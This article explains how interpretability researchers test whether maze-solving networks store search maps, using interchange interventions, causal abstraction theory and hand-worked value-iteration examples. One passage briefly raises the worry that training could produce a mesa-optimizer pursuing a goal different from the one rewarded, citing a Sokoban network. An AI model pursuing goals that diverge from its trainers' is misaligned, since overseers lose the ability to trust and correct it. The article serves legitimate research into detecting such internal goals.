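# Testing search maps in neural networks one cell at a time or as a whole

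## Search maps and how interchange interventions test for them

A neural network can learn to solve mazes from examples alone, but we can't tell from its correct answers how it finds them. It may have learned a search algorithm, and its internal numbers may include the map that such an algorithm needs, with an entry for every cell (square) of the grid. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, can test this. They copy part of the network's internal state from a run on one maze into a run on another, then check whether the network behaves as the search algorithm would after the same replacement.

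### Two algorithms and the maps they keep

Breadth-first search explores a maze in rounds, moving outward from a starting cell, which here is the goal. It keeps a visited set, which is a yes-or-no mark for each cell showing whether the search has reached it, and a frontier, which holds the cells to expand next. Both start with only the goal. In each round, the algorithm marks every unvisited open neighbour of the frontier cells, and these newly marked cells become the next frontier. A cell is marked in the first round that reaches it, so the number of that round is the cell's distance from the goal in steps.

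Value iteration computes the distances themselves. It keeps a value map, a number for every cell saying how good it is to be there, which in a maze can simply be the number of steps to the goal. The algorithm improves the map in sweeps, and each sweep updates every cell at once by the same rule:

new value of a cell = 1 + the smallest old value among its open neighbours, with the goal fixed at 0.

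In a corridor of four cells with the goal at the right end, every cell starts at zero. The first sweep gives 1, 1, 1, 0; the second gives 2, 2, 1, 0; and the third gives 3, 2, 1, 0. Further sweeps change nothing. A traveller can reach the goal from any cell by always stepping to the neighbour with the smallest number.

The two algorithms are closely related. If every cell except the goal starts at infinity instead of zero, correct distances spread outward by one cell per sweep. After *k* sweeps, the cells with finite values are exactly those that breadth-first search has visited after *k* rounds. The value map holds more information, because the visited set records only whether the search has reached a cell, not the round in which it did.

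Some recent maze solvers visibly use search maps. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a network in which a front of activity spreads from the goal and reaches each cell once, at a time set by the cell's distance from the goal. The front leaves behind quantities that grow with that distance, and the paper identifies it with breadth-first search. The solver in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) has a hidden layer that settles into a distance-like field over the cells. The field's value at a cell *d* steps from the goal first becomes nonzero after *d* + 1 updates. On Maze-Hard, a benchmark of 30 × 30 mazes, the solver solved 99.9% of the test mazes with this layer and none without it. The designers know where the map is because they built the layer that holds it. An ordinary trained network has no place set aside for a map, so the tester has to find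 out whether one formed at all.

### Swapping part of a computation

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A single activation rarely has an obvious meaning, so a claim about what the network computes also needs a high-level model and an alignment. The high-level model is the algorithm the network is supposed to run, written as variables and the rules that compute them. The alignment maps each variable to the activations that carry it.

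An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that correctly adds three numbers. Its hidden layer has three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. According to the hypothesis, the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S1, holds the third number as w, and then adds S1 and w. The alignment places S1 at L3.

The tester picks a base, the input whose run will be altered, and a source, the input whose run supplies the replacement. Suppose the base is [1, 3, 5], with output 9, and the source is [4, 5, 6], with output 15. In the high-level model, S1 is 4 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the 4 with the 9, while w stays at 5, changes the model's output to 14. The tester then makes the matching replacement in the network by running it on the base and overwriting L3 with its activation from the source. This pair of replacements is an interchange intervention.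 If the network now outputs 14, that is one piece of evidence that L3 carries S1.

The test is informative because neither input produces 14 on its own. If the network ignored L3, it would still output 9. If L3 already held the finished sum and the network passed it straight to the output, the result would be 15.

The network and the high-level model could agree on one pair by chance. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues use the same example with other numbers and require agreement for every base and every source. With the digits 0 to 9, that means 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. Mazes have too many pairs to run them all, so testers sample them and report the interchange accuracy, which is the share of interventions after which the network's output equals the high-level model's output. The Stanford AI Lab points out that even a network that makes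 no mistakes on ordinary inputs can score low, because it may have found a good solution that differs from the high-level model's.

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, other researchers call the network half of the procedure activation patching or resampling ablation. The paper defines an interchange intervention as fixing a variable to the value it would take on a different input. Every copied value therefore comes from a real input, which is not true of methods that insert zeros or random noise.

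Applying the test to a maze requires choosing the pairs carefully. Suppose two mazes have the same walls and the traveller stands halfway along a corridor in both, with the goal at the left end in the base and at the right end in the source. The tester copies the activations said to carry the value map from the source to the base. The high-level model predicts a step to the right, and if the network still steps left, the copied activations did not control the choice. A step to the right is weaker evidence that they carry the value map, because copying only the goal's position or a finished decision to go right would have the same effect. Unlike the 14 in the earlier example, it is not an outcome that only the hypothesis being tested predicts. Placing the traveller differently in the two mazes helps, because the source's map and the source's decision can then lead to different moves.

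### Why decoding a map is not enough

Training a probe takes less computation. A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that learns to predict some quantity from activations, such as a cell's distance from the goal. Probes are useful for proposing alignments, because a large network has far too many to test one by one. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the rest of the network uses it.

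Geiger, Lu and their co-authors use a small network to show that a probe can find values that don't affect the output. From inputs *i*, *j* and *k*, the network computes three hidden numbers, *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle number affects the output. A probe reads *i* + *j* and *k* perfectly, as the two-step hypothesis about addition predicts. But when the hidden value of *i* + *j* for the base input (1, 2, 3) is replaced with its value for the source input (4, 5, 6), the high-level model predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, while the network still outputs 6.

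In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) report a similar result for a trained maze solver, a network of 27 million parameters that repeatedly updates one slow and one fast internal state. Probes could tell whether the network's path joins start and goal with 94.5% accuracy from the slow state and 92.3% from the fast one. Deleting the directions that the probes used changed the network's behaviour about as little as deleting random directions. Replacing a whole state with the one from a different maze had a much larger effect, which differed between the two states even though their probe accuracies were similar. From step 4 onward, replacing the fast state destroyed 43–56% of the valid paths, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the last step.

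Deleting one direction could do little even if the information mattered, because the network may hold the same information along several directions. A drop in valid paths shows that the fast state matters for the route, but not that it holds a value map or any other particular variable. Showing that it does would require the altered output to match a prediction.

Language models are a more striking case because the unused information would have improved their decisions. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models navigating 5 × 5 grids, seeing only the adjacent cells at each step. A linear probe estimated, for each of the four possible moves, the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the grid revealed so far. On between 34.2% and 58.3% of decisions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move and the model chose a worse one.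 The opposite happened on at most 1.8%. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the choice. Luo and colleagues also learned a set of directions from how activations shift when a cell changes from free to blocked. Pushing along those directions influenced the models' preferences more consistently, particularly in later layers. The probe's weak effect therefore doesn't show that the distances are inert, since the best direction for reading a value may not be the best one for changing behaviour.

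The same doubt applies to patterns that look like a search in progress. Earlier work had found what looked like breadth-first exploration of a graph in models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares these models with matched controls, which reproduced or inverted the pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

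*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clean positive result from transformers that execute small state machines, which move from state to state as they read symbols. The base and source runs shared the machine and all the later symbols, and differed only in the early ones. In each of ten models, copying a single vector of 128 numbers at position 8 made all 24 remaining positions follow the source's execution exactly, in 237 of 237 pairs. The count includes only pairs for which the predicted continuation differs from the base's own, so a network that ignored the swap would have scored zero.

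### One variable or many

A state machine is in one state at a time, so it is fairly clear what to swap. A value map for a maze of *N* cells is a list of *N* numbers, which the high-level model can represent either as one whole-map variable holding the full list or as *N* cell variables holding one number each. Both versions describe the same algorithm and give the same outputs on every ordinary maze.

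If the high-level model has a single variable for the whole map, the tester can only replace the entire array with one from another maze. The tester can also replace the value of one cell, or of any group of cells, if each cell has its own variable. A 30 × 30 grid has 900 cells and so 2<sup>900</sup> − 1 possible groups, and the high-level model makes a prediction for each group that the network's behavior could contradict. With cell variables, the alignment must also specify where the network stores each cell's number, not just a region that contains the whole map.

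Failures on the stricter test, which changes one cell at a time, are harder to interpret. In a finished value map, neighbouring open cells never differ by more than one step. Changing a single cell can put a 9 next to a 2, and the activations may then form an off-distribution state, a pattern that no ordinary input produces. If the network responds wrongly, it may be because it does not store the map cell by cell, or because its training did not prepare it for such a map. A whole map copied from a source maze is one that some maze produces, though it may not fit the walls of the base maze.

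Whether to swap a search map one cell at a time or as a whole matters for any claim that a trained network searches internally. Swapping the whole map can succeed even if the network stores it as one entangled pattern and reacts to it as a unit, but if the network runs value iteration, each cell's entry must depend on its neighbours' entries. Part of the interest in such claims comes from the worry that training might produce a network that itself pursues a goal, and that this goal might differ from the one the trainers rewarded. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) uses the term mesa-optimizer, introduced in 2019, for an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and gives as an example a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The training reward deducted 0.1 for every step, yet the values that the paper finds in the network's activations do not capture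 the length of a plan. The paper considers this mismatch benign. Checking for a similar mismatch in another network requires knowing which activations carry the values and whether they work as values, and a test that moves the map only as a block cannot show which entries drive a decision.

### The evidence so far

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have run both the whole-map swap and the cell-by-cell swap on matched inputs for a value map or a visited set, though such an experiment could be reported in an appendix or a forum post. The available evidence comes from related maps.

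Some of the evidence concerns the location of the goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) redirects a network that steers a mouse through a maze by modifying a single activation. This does not always work, and it works less well for targets far from the path to the top right corner. The intervention changes one position, but the experimenters chose the new value themselves instead of copying it from a source run. In the Sokoban network, the map consists of planned moves held in channels. Each channel is an array of activations with one number per spatial position. Probes trained on the network gave weight both to these channels and to others that merely correlated with them, and interventions based on the probes had less effect than interventions on the channels themselves.

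The closest analogue of a visited set comes from graph search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes that the token for each vertex stores a list of the other vertices the search can reach from it, and that the network extends all these lists simultaneously. For example, if 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the network would add 5 to the list for 1.

Two studies intervene on single cells in maze solvers without using a source maze. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added noise to one cell's activations and measured how far the disturbance spread. In one of their two networks, 58% of the change within the high-level state stayed within one step along the path, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. That suggests storage by location, but noise has no counterpart in a high-level model, so there is no predicted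 output to compare the result with. Zhou and colleagues froze each pixel of a recurrent maze network when that pixel's answer first appeared, and the network solved none of 32 mazes. When they froze each pixel four iterations later, the network solved all of them, so an entry can evidently be readable before the rest of the computation can use it.

The closest thing to a matched comparison concerns the contents of the board. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B pairs of 7 × 7 text grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations for the whole grid in some runs, for only the altered cells in others, and also at two sites outside the grid. Copying at a single layer never changed the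 model's move in 456 runs. Copying at all layers at once did change it. The single-layer patches may have had no effect because they left in place whatever other tokens had already picked up from the grid at earlier layers. Since the whole-grid and altered-cell patches both failed at every layer tested individually, those runs cannot show whether the model treats the board as one variable or as many.

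## What theory says about one map variable and many cell variables

In the experiments on text grids, copying the whole grid and copying only the altered cells both failed. But under the theory of causal abstraction, which states when an algorithm accurately describes a network, the two tests can also give different results. A network can pass every whole-map swap and fail on single cells, or pass on every single cell and fail on the whole map.

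### When an algorithm describes a network

The theory treats both a network and a high-level model as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from the others. In the network, every activation is a variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines constructive abstraction, the relation that has to hold between the network and the high-level model.

The tester first sorts the activations into blocks that don't overlap, one for each high-level variable, and puts any activations with no counterpart in the algorithm into a leftover block. Each high-level variable also needs a decoder, a function that turns the activations in its block into a value of that variable. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if the following holds for every intervention that fixes whole blocks:

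decoded result of the network under the intervention = result of the high-level model under the decoded intervention.

The equation means that intervening on the network and then decoding gives the same result as decoding the intervention and then running the algorithm. This holds for every high-level variable, including the intermediate ones.

In a hand-built network described by Geiger and colleagues, for example, one block consists of two neurons that compute max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>). Both are zero if the first two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive otherwise. Together they encode the variable "the first two inputs are equal", and the decoder returns "yes" when the two neurons have the same value.

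The tester can build the decoders automatically by mapping each activation pattern that occurs in a run to the high-level variable's value on the same input. If two mazes produce identical activations in a block but have different value maps, no decoder exists, and the alignment fails before the tester makes any swaps.

Decoders built this way cover only patterns that real inputs produce. Interchange interventions therefore check a weaker relation, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls interchange abstraction. Different blocks may still take their patterns from different inputs, so with cell variables the tester can build maps that no single maze would produce.

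### Merging cells into one map

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations. Marginalisation removes variables and links their parents directly to their children. Variable merge combines several variables into one, whose value is the list of the old values. Value merge treats several values of a variable as the same value.

A whole-map variable is a variable merge of the cell variables. Suppose that each cell *c* has a block *B<sub>c</sub>* and a decoder *d<sub>c</sub>*, and that the network and the high-level model agree under every joint intervention, meaning any choice of cells with any values that the decoders cover. Let the whole map's block consist of all the *B<sub>c</sub>* together, and let its decoder apply each *d<sub>c</sub>* to its own block and return the list of results. Fixing the whole block fixes every cell's block at once, which is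 one of these joint interventions. The high-level model computes the same thing whether the values are in separate cell variables or in a single list variable, so the network also agrees with the whole-map model. A whole-map swap is a joint intervention in which all the cells take their values from the same source.

A full high-level model of value iteration has a variable for each cell at each sweep. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) allows variables to be merged into a cluster only if no chain of influence leaves the cluster and comes back. The cells of one sweep meet this condition because each sweep reads only the one before. Successive values of a single cell do not, because each value influences the neighbouring cells in the next sweep, and those influence the original cell in the sweep after that. A whole-map variable therefore holds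 the map after one particular sweep.

Value merges can fail in a less obvious way. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. Its three hidden neurons hold max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the output is half their sum. The example marginalises the third neuron, merges the other two into a pair, and then merges the pair's values into one bit, which is 1 if *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as *x*<sub>2</sub> and 0 otherwise. The resulting algorithm outputs *x*<sub>1</sub> if the bit is 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> if it is 0.

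The last of the three steps fails under intervention, although Geiger and colleagues present all three as exact. With inputs 7 and 4, the pair is (3, 0). Copying in the pair (5, 0) from a run on 9 and 4 makes the network output (5 + 0 + 7 + 4) / 2 = 8. Both pairs correspond to the same bit, so the algorithm still outputs 7.

This merge breaks a condition that Xia and Bareinboim call abstract invariance, which requires that two low-level values share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of one kind that raises the rate of heart disease and another that lowers it. An intervention that sets the total has no definite effect because it doesn't specify how much of each kind there is.

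Turning a value map into a visited set is also a value merge. If unreached cells start at infinity, the merge replaces every finite distance with "visited" and infinity with "unvisited". The sweeps satisfy the condition because, apart from the goal, a cell's next value is finite exactly when an open neighbour's value is finite. But choosing the next step requires distinguishing a neighbour at distance 2 from one at distance 9, and the merge labels both "visited". The merge is therefore safe for a network that reports whether a path exists, but not for one that outputs the next step.

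Even in the safe case, the merged model differs slightly from breadth-first search. It recomputes each cell's mark from its neighbours in every sweep, so it can remove a mark, which breadth-first search never does. The two agree on every ordinary maze but differ once a tester marks a distant cell by hand.

Because merging discards structure, a merged variable can pass a test that the separate variables fail. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In each layer they looked for a subspace, a set of directions in activation space, that carried one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. They found each individual number up to layer 4, but by layer 11 they found only the full sum. The full sum passed perfectly at every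 layer, including early layers where the network had not yet added anything.

Pîslar and colleagues call the full-sum model trivial because its output just copies its one variable. Its perfect score shows only that the subspace carries everything the output depends on. Testing a whole-map variable shows more than that if the walls and the traveller's position reach the output by another route. But a network that stored only the goal's position could also pass the test.

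### A map that moves only as a whole

Suppose that a network stores the values of two cells, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, in two neurons:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>.

Later layers recover the first cell as (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>) / 2 and the second as (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>) / 2. Let the base map be (3, 1) and the source map (6, 2). The neurons then hold (4, 2) in the base run and (8, 4) in the source run. Replacing both neurons' base values with their source values gives (8, 4), from which later layers recover the source map, (6, 2).

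If a tester aligns the first cell with *h*<sub>1</sub>, they will expect swapping that neuron alone to produce the map (6, 1). Instead, the swap leaves the neurons at (8, 2), which later layers decode as (5, 3). Both cells have changed, and neither has the predicted value. In general, swapping *h*<sub>1</sub> adds half the difference between the two maps' totals to each cell. If that difference is odd, whole-number distances become fractional, which is impossible in a maze.

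The network does hold two separate numbers, so the failure comes from the alignment. Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, looks for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. The tester chooses a layer and the number of directions to give each high-level variable. The search then repeats four steps:

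1. Run the network on a base and a source, and express both sets of activations in a new coordinate system, a rotation of the original one.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

The search does not change the network's weights. In the two-cell example, it can succeed by rotating the axes 45 degrees, so that one axis follows *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> and the other *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>. Swapping only the first coordinate changes the neurons from (4, 2) to (7, 5), which later layers read as (6, 1), as predicted. Neither neuron had its new value in either original run, so swapping whole neurons could not have produced this state.

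Trained networks can show the same problem. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal), and tested whether it computes each pair's equality relation separately. The best interchange accuracy they found was 73% with groups of neurons and 100% with learned directions, where guessing gives 50%. A tester restricted to neurons would have wrongly rejected the hypothesis. However, a search over many directions can also find alignments that mean little.

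The method can also test whether one variable is really several. After finding a subspace that carries a variable, the tester can learn a second rotation inside it and look for parts that carry something simpler. In the network that compared pairs, the subspace for "the first pair is equal" contained no usable trace of the first object's identity (about 51% accuracy). The result was the opposite in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Part of the subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "taxi" and "car", carried the identity of a single word with up to 98% accuracy, so the subspace stored the two words rather than one relation. In a search map, the first rotation would find the whole map, and the second would look for its cells.

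A rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so it can't separate every pair of cells. If the neurons held *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, no rotation would allow an exact swap of the first cell alone, but an invertible linear map, which can change the angle between the axes, would. Some codes are not linear. Geiger and colleagues cite recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence, which stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. Two positions holding the same symbol then share one line in activation space. If a map were stored this way, no linear change of basis could separate such entries.

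### Cells that pass one at a time

Passing on every single cell doesn't guarantee that the whole map will pass. Suppose that a network computes two cell values from inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, with *m*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> in every ordinary run, and that the inputs also reach the output by another path:

output = *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>)(*m*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>).

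In the high-level model, the output is *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>. The network always agrees with this model on ordinary inputs, because both brackets are zero, and after any single-cell swap, because one bracket is still zero. With base inputs (1, 2) and source inputs (4, 6), swapping the first cell gives 4 + 2 = 6, and swapping the second gives 1 + 6 = 7, both as predicted. Swapping both cells gives 4 + 6 + 3 × 4 = 22, but the high-level model predicts 10.

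Marginalisation explains how this can happen. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) define the test for one intermediate variable by first marginalising all the others. A test of the first cell therefore compares the network with a model in which *m*<sub>1</sub> is the only intermediate variable and the second cell's contribution is computed directly from the input. Passing the test for each of *N* cells confirms *N* one-variable models, but not the single model that contains all *N* variables and lets a tester change any combination of them at once.

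Testing pairs of cells would reveal the extra term in this network, but not in every network like it. If the term were a product of three brackets, one for each of three cells, it would be zero unless all three cells were swapped. More generally, a term with *k* brackets can go undetected in every test of fewer than *k* cells. Success on small groups is therefore evidence about larger groups only if such high-order interactions seem unlikely.

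A network can pass either the whole-map test or the single-cell test and fail the other. The network that stores sums and differences passes the whole-map test but fails the single-cell test under its neuron-by-neuron alignment, and the network with the product term does the reverse. The cell test covers the whole-map test only if it includes joint swaps, in particular the swap that takes every cell from one source. The formal definition of an interchange intervention already allows joint swaps, with several sources each supplying a different set of variables.

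### Which cells an update reads

In value iteration, given the walls, a cell's next value depends only on its open neighbours. *Causal Abstraction* defines one variable as a parent of another if changing the first, while everything else stays the same, can change the second. With a variable for each cell, the parents of a cell's next value are its neighbours' current values and the walls. If each sweep instead has one variable for the whole map, the diagram has a single arrow from each map to the next. That diagram can't show that a cell depends only on its neighbours, because it would look the same if every cell depended on every other.

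A whole-map swap can miss the difference. Suppose that unreached cells start at infinity, so that every map in an ordinary run contains exactly one zero, at the goal. A network could count the zeros in its map before each sweep, perform value iteration if there is exactly one, and leave the map unchanged otherwise. It would behave like value iteration on every ordinary maze and pass every whole-map swap, because the copied map also has exactly one zero. Yet each cell's next value depends on every entry in the map. Copying a zero into one distant cell, from a source maze whose goal is there, reveals this dependence. Value iteration would give that cell's open neighbours the value 1, whereas this network would stop updating because its map now has two zeros.

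Interchange accuracy may miss a violation of locality even when the high-level model has cell variables. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score depends only on the high-level model's output, not on its variables, rules or causal graph. A wrong update far from the traveller can leave the next move unchanged, so the swap still counts as a success. To test locality, the tester has to decode the map after the next sweep and compare it with the prediction cell by cell. Constructive abstraction already requires this comparison because its equation covers the intermediate variables.

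The predictions are specific. In a corridor of four cells with the finished map 3, 2, 1, 0, suppose that the tester changes the 1 to a 9. The next three sweeps should give:

| Sweeps after the change | Map |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 9, 0 |
| 1 | 3, 4, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

The altered cell recovers at once because the goal is next to it. The error moves one cell per sweep and leaves at the far end. If the first cell changed after a single sweep, the update would not be local. The tester needs to know how many sweeps the network performs in each layer, because two sweeps in one layer would move the error two cells.

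### One kind of value for every cell

Cell variables also let a tester check whether a network stores a distance of 5 in the same way everywhere in the maze. Variables that share a set of possible values have the same type, and the tester can copy a value from one to another. A typed interchange intervention replaces the activations for one cell in the base run with those for a different cell in the source run. The high-level model predicts that the base cell will then act as if it had the source cell's value. This test can't be done with a whole-map variable, because there is no second position to copy to.

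Typed swaps first proved useful in training. Geiger and colleagues used them on a 2 × 2 grid of handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training set left out certain digits at each position, so the top-right image, for example, was never a 1, 2 or 3. The researchers trained an image network on the task and on interchange interventions, with the high-level model supplying the correct outputs. The network answered 93.93% of the test grids correctly when swaps could cross positions, but 0.09% when each digit could only replace one at the same position. Both versions scored above 99% in training. Swapping across positions forced the network to handle digits in positions where they never appeared in the training images.

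Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, applied the idea to spelling. Language models usually read text in chunks of several letters, with no separate input for each letter. The researchers gave each character its own 16 of the 512 numbers in a chunk's hidden state, and trained the model with swaps between positions. In one task the model reverses a string. If the base is "abc" and the source is "def", copying the source's first character into the base's third place should change the output from "cba" to "dba". Huang and colleagues say that swapping only between matching positions would have taught the model to store a character together with its place.

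After this training, the vectors for a letter were similar wherever the letter appeared, so the researchers could average them and insert the average into words made of chunks that were not in the training data. In the version that writes its output letter by letter, accuracy at reversing such words rose from 5.73% to 87.72%. The training and the inserted averages together produced this gain. In both studies the training pushed the network towards a shared code, so neither shows that a maze solver would develop one by itself.

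In an existing maze solver, a typed swap also tests whether different cells encode distance the same way, and a network can fail this test while still having perfectly good cell variables. Suppose one cell stores its distance as it is and another stores double its distance. Swaps between matching positions work exactly, but a 6 copied from the first cell to the second acts as a 3 because the cells have different decoders. A cell's activations may also include its location, which a typed swap must leave behind, just as Huang and colleagues moved only the 16 numbers reserved for a character. If the typed swap succeeds, the tester can use the same maze as both base and source, so the walls match automatically.

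## What each swap predicts in an eight-cell maze

Before running a swap, the tester has to work out what the high-level model predicts. That is a lot of arithmetic in a large maze, but a 3 × 3 grid with a wall in the centre is small enough to do by hand. Its eight open cells form a ring, with numbers running clockwise from the top left:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | wall | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |

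The traveller stands on cell 0 and can step right to cell 1 or down to cell 7. The goal is cell 3 in the base and cell 6 in the source. The finished value maps are:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base map (goal 3) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Source map (goal 6) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The traveller steps to the neighbour with the smaller value. In the base, cell 1 holds 2 and cell 7 holds 4, so the traveller moves right to cell 1. In the source, cell 1 holds 3 and cell 7 holds 1, so it moves down to cell 7.

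### Reading the move at once

Suppose first that the network has finished its map and only reads it. Copying the whole source map into the base run puts a 3 in cell 1 and a 1 in cell 7, so the predicted move changes from right to down. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this kind of prediction the counterfactual label, which is the algorithm's output after the matching replacement is made in the algorithm.

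Seven of the eight single-cell swaps should leave the move at "right". The move depends only on cells 1 and 7, so swapping any of the other six has no effect. Swapping cell 1 raises its value from 2 to 3, which is still less than the 4 in cell 7. Swapping cell 7 lowers its value from 4 to 1, below the 2 in cell 1, so the move should change to "down".

A network that ignores the map and always steps right in this base therefore matches the high-level model on seven of the eight single-cell swaps, an interchange accuracy of 87.5%. For comparison, Geiger and colleagues describe a small logic network that gives the correct output for all four possible inputs but scores 81.25%, because it fails six of its 32 swaps.

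Swapping groups of cells makes the test harder to pass by accident. The ring has 255 possible groups, and the predicted move is "down" for the 128 that include cell 7. The network that ignores the map would match the prediction for only the other 127, just under half.

### Letting value iteration continue

The predictions change if the network is still running value iteration when the tester makes the swap. The base maze still has its goal at cell 3, so each sweep sets that cell to 0 and recomputes every other cell from its neighbours. The traveller stays on cell 0 throughout. These are the maps that follow a swap of cell 7 alone and a swap of the whole map, with the move that the traveller would make at each point:

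| Sweeps after the swap | Cell 7 swapped | Move | Whole map swapped | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 1 | down | 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1 | down |
| 1 | 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4 | right | 2, 3, 4, 0, 2, 1, 2, 1 | down |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | right | 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 | tie |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | right | 4, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 4, 3 | right |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | right | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | right |
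| 5 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | right | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | right |

After the single-cell swap, the first sweep removes the foreign 1 from cell 7, because a cell's new value doesn't depend on its old one. The same sweep still uses that 1 to update cells 0 and 6, so they drop from 3 to 2. The move is already "right" again, so a tester who reads it one sweep after the swap will see no effect. Value iteration predicts this result, but a network that ignores the map would also produce it, so this reading can't distinguish the two.

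The whole-map swap lasts longer because the copied values help maintain one another. Cell 7 keeps its 1 for one sweep because cell 6 holds a 0 when the sweep begins. By the second sweep, the copied 0 is gone and cells 1 and 7 tie at 3. By the third, the move is "right" again.

This timing depends partly on whether the swap overwrites the goal's own entry. The swap in the table does, replacing the 0 in cell 3 with a 3 until the next sweep resets it. If the tester leaves that entry at 0, the move is "right" again after two sweeps, with no tie in between.

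Swapping cell 6 lowers its value from 3 to 0, but the move stays "right" at first because the traveller isn't next to that cell. The first sweep uses the 0 to update cell 7 to 1, and the move becomes "down". After the second sweep, the move is "right" again. So the swap that flips the move is cell 7 if the tester reads the move immediately, and cell 6 if the tester reads it one sweep later. A network that ignores the map would not produce the sequence right, down, right.

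Repeated sweeps always remove the foreign values eventually. After *k* sweeps, a cell's value is the smallest total for any walk from it, counting one per step. A walk either stops at the goal, or continues for *k* steps and then adds the starting value of the cell where it ends. If no starting value is negative, the second kind of walk totals at least *k*, so its total can't be less than the true distance once *k* has reached that distance. The greatest distance in the ring is 4, so four sweeps are enough to restore the map. If the swap overwrote the goal's entry, a fifth may be needed, as it is for the whole-map swap in the table.

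### Repair in trained networks

Bansal, Emam and colleagues ran a very similar experiment in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022). Their networks repeatedly apply the same block of layers and output an image of the route. After 50 iterations on one 13 × 13 maze, the researchers replaced all the internal features with those from 50 iterations on a different maze, then let the network continue.

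The result depended on whether the network could re-read the maze. The two versions that receive the input again at every iteration recovered the route through the original maze in 97% and 100% of cases. Recovery took 34 and 29 iterations on average, compared with 24 and 22 for a normal run. The ring behaves similarly, taking five sweeps after the whole-map swap but four from a map of zeros. The versions that receive the maze only at the start recovered the route in 0% of cases, because the swap had removed the only trace of the original maze and the network then continued the source run.

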